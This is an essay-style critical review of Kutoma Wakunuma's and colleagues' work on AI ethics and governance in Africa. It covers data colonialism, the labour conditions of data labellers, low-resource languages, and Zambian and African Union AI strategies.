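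Their reason for the remark, that training data do not represent every region of the world, has dated less than the remark itself. Kunstuniversität Linz, an Austrian arts university, describes a talk by a researcher who develops AI tools for African languages. Mainstream AI developers class most of these languages as "low-resource", which means the languages lack digital text and the software to process it.

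This matters for the claim that generative AI could help preserve African languages. A model needs text or recordings to learn from, so the languages in most danger of disappearing may be the hardest to help. Swahili will probably benefit long before a language with few written records. A chatbot that works much better in English could give people a reason to stop using their own language online, which would leave less text for future models.

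Wakunuma and Eke report no test of ChatGPT in any African language. In a useful test, native speakers would judge its answers in one language at a time, including answers on practical subjects such as medicine doses. A good average score across a few widely spoken languages would be weak evidence of how well ChatGPT works in the continent's many smaller ones.

### The case for balance

Wakunuma and Eke discuss the benefits at such length because they think Africa has too much to lose by missing them. A country with few doctors or teachers loses more by delaying a useful tool than a country with plenty. They also fear that too much attention to harm would frighten the public, reduce investment and lead governments to overregulate.

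The point about shortages is good. A mediocre health chatbot might be a poor substitute for a doctor in Leicester but better than nothing in a village with no clinic. However, the same village may have nobody to notice when the chatbot is wrong, and a patient with no savings may be unable to recover from a mistake. Shortages increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm of such tools, which is a reason to test them quickly and not simply to be optimistic about them.

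The authors give no example of an African country where ethical criticism drove away investment or led to excessive regulation. They also hope that drawing attention to benefits will increase people's trust in the technology and acceptance of it. This is a different aim from assessing the technology, since people should trust a system only if it works.

Covering benefits and harms equally can also mislead when the evidence is uneven. Stahl and Eke also wanted a more balanced debate, because they thought earlier writers had neglected benefits, but they gave the maximum score for harm to 30 issues and for benefit to 11. These scores, which lie behind the 2024 paper, are more negative than a reader of that paper would guess.

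### The workers who label data

The 2024 paper mentions reports of labour exploitation in Africa during the development of OpenAI's model. Companies need people to label large amounts of material, some of it violent or abusive, so that a model can learn what to avoid. *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023), an article from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes labelling harmful content as often traumatising and reports pay of as little as $10 a day in low-income countries.

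One of these workers, Mophat Okinyi, moderated content for Sama, an OpenAI subcontractor. According to ICTworks' *African Digital Colonialism* (2025), Okinyi denounced the low wages and harsh conditions, then co-founded the Content Moderators Union, the first union for AI data workers in Africa. Okinyi now leads Techworker Community Africa, which represents more than 400 workers.

Wakunuma and Eke list new jobs as a benefit and exploitation as a harm, but the same jobs can be both. In some places, $10 a day may be more than many local alternatives pay, but that does not address the complaint about trauma. An employer could reduce the trauma with shorter shifts and medical care.

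Kate Kallot, who founded the Kenyan AI company Amini, said on The Interview podcast (*Kate Kallot, AI founder*, 2026) that many young people in the region, some with training in computer science, are left in labelling work, where "the least value is created". She also said that companies take much of the region's data for free, and compared this with colonisation.

### Data colonialism and algorithmic colonisation

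Data colonialism is the claim that taking data from people for outsiders' profit repeats the pattern of colonial extraction. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the idea in a 2019 article. On this view, technology companies treat the details of people's lives much as colonial powers treated land and minerals, as theirs to take. Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues observed in *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (2023) that the idea was gaining traction.

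In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made a related argument. Birhane objects to technology companies that present their expansion as a way to bank the "unbanked" or connect the "unconnected". Colonial powers also claimed to be helping the people they ruled. Birhane criticises how these companies operate but does not reject AI itself.

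In a version of the essay republished in The Elephant as *Algorithmic Colonisation of Africa* (2020), Birhane gives the example of Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping where people live across most of Africa, using satellite images, population data and software that recognises objects in pictures. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to produce knowledge about Africans without asking them. The map could still be useful, for instance to a health ministry planning vaccinations, so the objection is to who made the decision and who controls the result.

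Data colonialism is mainly about data taken out of Africa, while algorithmic colonisation also covers technology brought in. A foreign company that uses no African data could still impose its assumptions on a Zambian clinic through the software it sells.

Other writers use similar terms more broadly. Salami's *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (2024) is about foreign control of digital infrastructure. *Data Flows and Colonial Regimes in Africa* (Ndaka, Avila-Acosta and colleagues, 2025) applies "algorithmic colonialism" to the systems that recommend content online. It helps to distinguish these problems because they have different solutions. Higher wages would help data labellers, for example, but would not give an African university its own computing power.

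### How Wakunuma uses the idea

In their chapter on the future of responsible AI in the 2023 book, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma write that if the Global North owns and controls the datasets behind AI for Africa, this amounts to what many have described as data colonialism. They cite Couldry and Mejias for the term and Birhane for the argument that algorithms carry the interests and values of the people who develop them.

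They emphasize control more than extraction. They compare data and algorithms to COVID-19 vaccines, whose patent owners controlled who else could make them. Similarly, a country could buy an AI system but be unable to repair it, adapt it or build a competitor. They warn that relying too heavily on imported AI risks "neo-colonialism", the continuation of colonial dependence by economic means.

In the 2024 paper, Wakunuma and Eke warn against Africa becoming "a mere data provider for international AI systems", though they do not use the term "data colonialism". The decoloniality requirement that Eke and colleagues added in 2025 turns this criticism into a condition AI systems should meet.

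The warning is in some tension with the proposed remedy for bias. If foreign models work badly for Africans because they contain too little African data, the quickest solution is to give foreign companies more of it. That could improve the models but also deepen African dependence on them. The word "mere" suggests that Africans could supply data as long as they also own some of the resulting systems, share in the income or have the means to build their own.

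### African agency and foreign investment

Critics of the colonial comparison say it makes Africans look like passive victims. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke write that an anti-colonial account of AI can "externalize agency too completely" and hide differences within African societies. In *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* (2026), Barrett also finds terms such as data colonialism inadequate and points out that the gains from AI go to privileged groups within a few countries.

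The 2023 chapter by Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma gives two examples of African governments' own role, which the comparison with colonialism can hide. Kenya's government introduced facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to help its police, and Uganda's reportedly bought similar technology to spy on political opponents. Foreign companies supplied the systems, but African governments chose to buy them, and Ugandan dissidents have at least as much reason to worry about their government as about Huawei.

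The same chapter describes Africans building their own systems, including BACE Group, a Ghanaian company that developed facial recognition with more diverse data so that it would identify black faces accurately. Context's *African tech startups take aim at AI 'colonialism'* describes Lelapa AI, a research laboratory in Johannesburg, as one of several start-ups offering alternatives to Western systems.

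Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma also say that large technology companies improve Africa's skills and infrastructure. In the book's foreword, Coeckelbergh mentions Google's AI research centre in Ghana, which opened in 2019, and says that Chinese loans and investment have helped African manufacturing and telecommunications. But he warns that China could take over the role of the former colonial powers.

Data also differs from resources that colonial powers took, such as copper, because the original owner of a dataset can keep a copy after someone exports it. The loss must therefore be of something other than the data itself, such as privacy, payment or bargaining power, and a critic should say which.

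Defenders of the comparison can accept most of this. Colonial rule also relied on local partners and built useful railways, so African participation and some African gain don't show that the terms are fair. Nyamnjoh and Timcke themselves credit the anti-colonial account with showing that Africa already supplies labour, minerals and data to the AI industry while others capture much of the value. The comparison also need not imply that people are passive, since Kallot uses it while running an African AI company.

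This reply fits particular arrangements, such as a labelling contract or a dataset that only a foreign company can use, better than it fits AI in Africa as a whole, which includes Ghanaian start-ups and Ugandan surveillance. Some researchers are trying to make the idea specific enough to apply case by case. RAi UK's *Decolonising AI* describes a workshop that Eke organised with Gisela Reyes Cruz, where participants called for a list of requirements and a way to check whether an AI system meets them.

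## Her proposals for governing AI and her work with policymakers

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. Wakunuma and her co-authors want African countries to design theirs around their own values, resources and risks instead of copying another region's, an approach called context-specific governance. They argue for this in a 2022 conference paper, a chapter of the 2023 book and the closing part of the 2024 paper on generative AI. The 2024 proposals are more specific than those of 2023 and closer to European law.

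### Governance and the Sustainable Development Goals

In *Responsible AI, SDGs, and AI Governance in Africa*, Wakunuma, Ogoh and colleagues (2022) examined how AI governance affects the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims on subjects such as poverty, health and education that governments agreed to pursue by 2030. They used two sources that track government policy: one run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and an index of countries' readiness for AI. They found a clear link between AI development and progress towards the goals. They also found that African countries had fallen behind others in the Global South in setting up ways to govern AI, which they said had far-reaching implications for the goals.

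Comparing Africa with the rest of the Global South is fairer than comparing it with Europe, although Brazil and India still have far more money and officials than Malawi. The link with the goals does not show that governance structures help a country reach them, because a government with competent ministries will probably be better at both writing AI policy and running schools.

Policy trackers can also be slow. Zambia launched its AI strategy in November 2024, but the current entry in the OECD's database, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026), dates from April 2026. Unless there was an earlier entry, anyone relying on the database would have missed the strategy for 17 months.

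### The 2023 roadmap

In *Towards Shaping the Future of Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma (2023) write that achieving responsible AI in Africa is primarily the job of Africans. They set out a three-part roadmap and add a fourth proposal about international negotiations.

| Proposal | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what AI is for | Policymakers, researchers, companies and others across the continent | Start from Africans' needs, hopes and fears, develop African data and algorithms, and use AI to reduce inequality |
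| Identify the relevant values | People from every part of the AI field | Draw on traditions such as Ubuntu, and use them in design, risk assessment and evaluation |
| Involve more people | Policymakers, industry, academics and citizens of different countries, languages, genders and incomes | Write the rules together |
| Take part in global discussions | African countries, separately and as a region | Work out their own position first, then bring it to the table along with data, skills and staff |

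The chapter mentions M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that uses AI to review loan applications, including those from people who live far from a bank. If a similar lender followed the roadmap, it would first agree with borrowers and regulators on the system's purpose, such as reaching rural customers. They would then discuss values, such as whether a family's repayment record should count for or against one of its members, and borrowers would help write the rules.

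The roadmap has no procedure for settling disagreements between these people, such as when borrowers want easy approval and lenders want their money back. It also does not set deadlines, budgets or an order of priority, or name an institution to lead the work.

Eke and colleagues also want Africans to define their values and needs before accepting international frameworks. By 2023 it was too late for that, because Zambia and UNESCO's other members had already adopted the Recommendation on AI ethics, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

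### The 2024 proposals

Wakunuma and Eke discuss regulation in the last part of *Africa, ChatGPT, and Generative AI Systems*. They often name only "Africa" as the actor, so the middle column below lists the body that would normally have the power to act.

| Area | Who would act | What Wakunuma and Eke want |
|---|---|---|
| General regulation | Parliaments and regulators | Require AI systems to be fair and transparent, and their makers to reduce bias |
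| Ethical guidelines | Governments, with citizens | Reflect people's values and experience |
| Training data | Regulators and developers | Make the data behind language models representative |
| Education | Education ministries | Set standards for the use of AI |
| Farming | Agriculture ministries | Give farmers a fair chance to use new tools |
| Healthcare | Health ministries and regulators | Protect patient records from misuse and security breaches |
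| Public services | Any public body using AI | Let citizens challenge the system and seek redress |
| Business | Trade ministries and regulators | Align rules with international standards so that companies can compete fairly |

The proposal for public services is the most useful because it gives citizens a way to challenge mistaken decisions. If a program wrongly stopped a widow's welfare payments, she could demand an explanation and have somebody correct the mistake. The proposal on farming is less useful because it would be compatible with almost any policy.

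### The EU AI Act as a model

Wakunuma and Eke suggest that African countries draw inspiration from the EU AI Act, which they praise for protecting safety and fundamental rights and for requiring tests of the data behind AI systems. Their statement that the Act prohibits AI systems capable of causing harm is too broad. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, and allows many other risky systems if their makers meet conditions. A ban on all systems capable of causing harm would include software for diagnosing cancer, since a wrong diagnosis can kill.

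The paper calls for African policies that are "comparable to international standards and meticulously tailored to the African context". These aims are compatible if African laws protect people as well as international standards do, but in ways that suit local conditions. They conflict if a local value requires less protection than the European rule, or if foreign companies will accept only the European wording. The paper does not specify which parts of the Act to keep and which to change.

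### Working through privacy

The authors give privacy as an example of a concept that people treat as universal but that varies between cultures. They do not describe any particular difference, and their proposals on privacy would be familiar to a European lawyer. They want confidential patient records, redress, and consent that fits the context or that people can revisit over time. They also recommend techniques such as federated learning, which lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient records.

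The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and remains in force alongside the AI Act. A country that wanted to follow Europe on privacy would therefore start with the GDPR. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect data protection laws to play a key role in regulating AI in Africa too.

Suppose a lender in rural Zambia uses phone records to decide who gets a loan, and several relatives share one phone. The records then describe the whole household, though only one person has applied. A law that pursued both of the paper's aims might look like this:

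| Issue | Keep from the European model | Change or add |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The lender takes only the data it needs for a stated purpose | It must ask whether other people use the phone |
| Explanation | The applicant learns how the lender will use the data | Staff explain it aloud in the applicant's language |
| Objection | The applicant can object | Relatives who use the phone can object too, and a local body can speak for a village that the scoring harms |
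| Review | A person reconsiders an automated refusal | The applicant can ask for this by phone or at a local office |
| Enforcement | An independent regulator can impose fines | The regulator starts with the most dangerous uses because it has few inspectors |

Most of the changes concern language, distance, shared phones and a small budget. Only the right of relatives and villages to object reflects a more communal idea of privacy, but European law would already treat a relative's messages as that relative's own data. Ideas of privacy may vary a good deal between cultures without requiring a very different law.

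The applicant should keep a personal right to object, like the woman's veto over her genetic records. Otherwise a village head could agree to the scoring on everyone's behalf. Governments could also cite culture to excuse surveillance. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers some protection against this because it includes an explicit right to privacy, which is missing from the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty.

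### Whether to borrow European rules

The best reason to borrow the text of an existing law is that others have already applied it. A Zambian judge interpreting a clause taken from the GDPR could read years of European decisions about it. This applies less to the AI Act, because it came into force only in August 2024 and its duties take effect in stages.

Market access is a second reason. A Ghanaian company selling facial recognition in Europe must meet European rules whatever the law at home, and similar rules in Ghana would spare it from designing the product twice. But a matching law would not by itself open the European market, and it would do little for a company that sells only to Cameroonian farmers. Borrowing European rules may help more with imports. A large foreign supplier that already follows them can easily do so in Zambia, but it might ignore a small country with unique requirements.

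The first objection is cost, since testing data and inspecting companies takes specialists whom many governments do not have. Wakunuma and Eke cite a call by the UN's Economic Commission for Africa for countries to spend at least 1% of GDP on research and development. On the income figures in Wakunuma's 2021 study, 1% would be $3 per person a year in Malawi and $456 in the Netherlands.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* discusses the plans of Kenya and Zambia and notes that governments have not secured compliance with their data protection laws, so it is unclear how they will do so for AI. Zambia ranked 92nd of 138 places in a 2024 index of responsible AI. A copied law that goes unenforced may be worse than a short, enforced one, because citizens will think they have protection.

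The third objection is that borrowed rules reflect someone else's priorities. The EU wrote its Act for a market with plenty of AI companies and officials, while a country that imports most of its AI might care more about being able to repair a system or move its data to another supplier. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, argues that African values and experiences make home-grown regulation crucial.

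Countries could sensibly borrow definitions and individual rights from the Act, since foreign experience helps most with these, and decide locally which uses of AI to regulate first and who should enforce the rules.

### The workshops in Zambia

Wakunuma has taken her argument to Zambian lawmakers. She held her first AI workshop with members of parliament in November 2024, and De Montfort University reported in February 2025 that the last of the series would take place in March. The International Science Partnerships Fund, a British government scheme for international research, paid for the workshops. She aimed to help shape AI policy, and said policymakers should ensure that the systems they introduce suit the country's problems and respect people's privacy.

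She said the workshops had revealed "varying levels of understanding of AI" and an urgent need for education, and she reported a clear call to bridge the gap between the groups involved in policy. This is plausible, and it matters for the proposals above because members of parliament who do not understand how a system works will struggle to decide which parts of a foreign law to change. But the university's article, published before the final workshop, does not give the number of participants or describe any test of what they knew before and after.

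### Zambia's AI strategy

The workshops can hardly have shaped Zambia's current strategy, because the government launched it in the same month as the first workshop. The Global Center on AI Governance says the Ministry of Technology and Science led the process, with technical assistance from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and an American aid programme. Its article, the OECD entry and CIPIT's *Zambia's National AI Strategy* do not mention Wakunuma or the workshops. These accounts are short and would not list everyone who advised the government, so they are only weak evidence that she had no influence.

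Zambia's AI strategy shares some of her aims. It includes ethical regulation, better data and AI education from primary school upwards, and provides for a National AI Council to oversee the work. It also commits the country to following UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD's AI principles and the African Union's strategy, which makes it "comparable" in the 2024 paper's sense.

The tailoring is mostly in the government's economic priorities, which include mining and agriculture. The ethical principles that the OECD lists (fairness, transparency, accountability, data privacy, inclusivity and sustainable development) could come from almost any country. The 2023 roadmap names humanism among the African traditions to draw on, probably meaning the philosophy of Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's first president. Humanism does not appear in the OECD's summary.

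According to CIPIT, the plan was to set up governance structures and launch pilot projects within 100 days, develop regulation and education programmes in the first year, and extend AI across key sectors in the second. The Global Center on AI Governance thought the timetable too short even to fix basic problems such as unreliable power and poor connectivity.

The strategy expires at the end of 2026. In June, experts met in Lusaka to discuss a UNESCO assessment of the country's readiness for AI, which will inform the next strategy, according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026). Abdul Lamin, a regional head at UNESCO, warned there that having a strategy did not mean the country's institutions were ready. The next strategy will be a better test of Wakunuma's influence because it is being drafted after her workshops. If it contains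 a right to redress or a definition of privacy that takes account of families, researchers could ask the drafters where the idea came from.

Zambia is also trying to protect its interests through negotiation. In August 2026 it opened talks with China about AI infrastructure, skills and locally tailored applications. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that Zambian officials had attached conditions about sovereignty. Contracts may protect a country that buys most of its AI abroad as much as legislation does. For example, a health ministry could refuse to pay for a diagnostic program until the supplier had tested it on Zambian patients and let local experts inspect it.

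### The African Commission and UNESCO

In 2024, before the first Zambian workshop, Wakunuma accepted an invitation to speak about AI governance and ethics at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter. The Commission is a good place to discuss privacy because the Charter has no explicit right to it. The Charter also recognises both individual rights and the rights of peoples. De Montfort University mentions the invitation but not what she told the Commission.

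She also belongs to two UNESCO groups, Women for Ethical AI and AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. As a member of both, she was invited to an International Women's Day discussion in Paris on 9 March 2026. In De Montfort University's *DMU researcher invited to address UNESCO on ethical artificial intelligence*, published on 6 March, she said that a handful of large technology companies develop AI, and that their decisions can influence national policy and eventually affect local communities, especially women. She said that women make up 12% of AI researchers and 33% of researchers in science. She added that some groups cannot afford the technology and asked, "Why not have everybody at the table?"

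This extends the 2023 roadmap's call for wider involvement, which was addressed to African governments, to the companies that build the models. It does not specify what people could do once they were included. A company can consult Zambian women and then ignore them, so being consulted matters less than being able to delay a product, obtain information about it or claim compensation for harm.

### The African Union's strategy

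Ministers of the African Union's member states adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, a month after the paper by Wakunuma and Eke came out. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) contains much of what she and her co-authors had asked for:

- ethical guidelines adapted to Africa
- more diverse data and a larger African role in global AI governance
- open public consultation on national strategies
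- model laws, drawn from global and regional experience, that each country can adapt

Its drafters list the EU AI Act and Canadian and British proposals among the foreign examples to consider. But they recommend that governments first apply and amend existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data, and then look for gaps. This addresses the tension in the 2024 paper more practically than the paper itself does, because a country can begin before it has drafted an AI law.

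The drafters also go further than Wakunuma and her co-authors in naming institutions and tools. They propose a regional ethics board to review plans for large AI systems, standards for what governments buy, and public registers that list the AI systems in use and explain how to complain. A register would help the widow who lost her welfare payments, because she couldn't challenge the program without knowing it was involved.

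None of this shows that Wakunuma influenced the strategy. Her name does not appear in its acknowledgements, although they also include thanks to unnamed African experts. UNESCO gave technical support, and many of the shared ideas were already widespread.

The strategy is not binding, and its implementation period is 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In late October 2026, regulators, judges, campaigners and others assessed it in a role-playing exercise at a school on internet governance in Accra. A participant wrote in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* that the strategy commits strongly to rights and inclusion but offers few ways to make those commitments binding, funded or enforceable. The same criticism applies to the 2023 roadmap, which, like the strategy, is clearer about what Africans should want than about who will pay for it.

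### Who gets a say

Of the proposals, public participation depends most on what governments do in practice. Kenya's government held focus groups and town hall meetings and ran online surveys for its 2025 AI strategy, and Zambia's government also consulted widely. But the Global Center on AI Governance reports that experts are concerned that only a few elite groups know enough about new technologies to take part. A consultation held in English in the capital could meet the roadmap's wording but leave out most of the people it was meant to include.

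Njaaga writes in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that the new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages and data ownership. In October 2026, Whitehead's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* described what appears to be the same council, which will examine how AI policies affect participation, culture and democracy as Kenya approaches its 2027 election.

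The council's remit closely matches the third part of the 2023 roadmap, but its role is advisory, so governments can ignore its advice. It would have more influence if it published that advice and governments had to reply in public. It could also hold meetings outside capital cities and in local languages.
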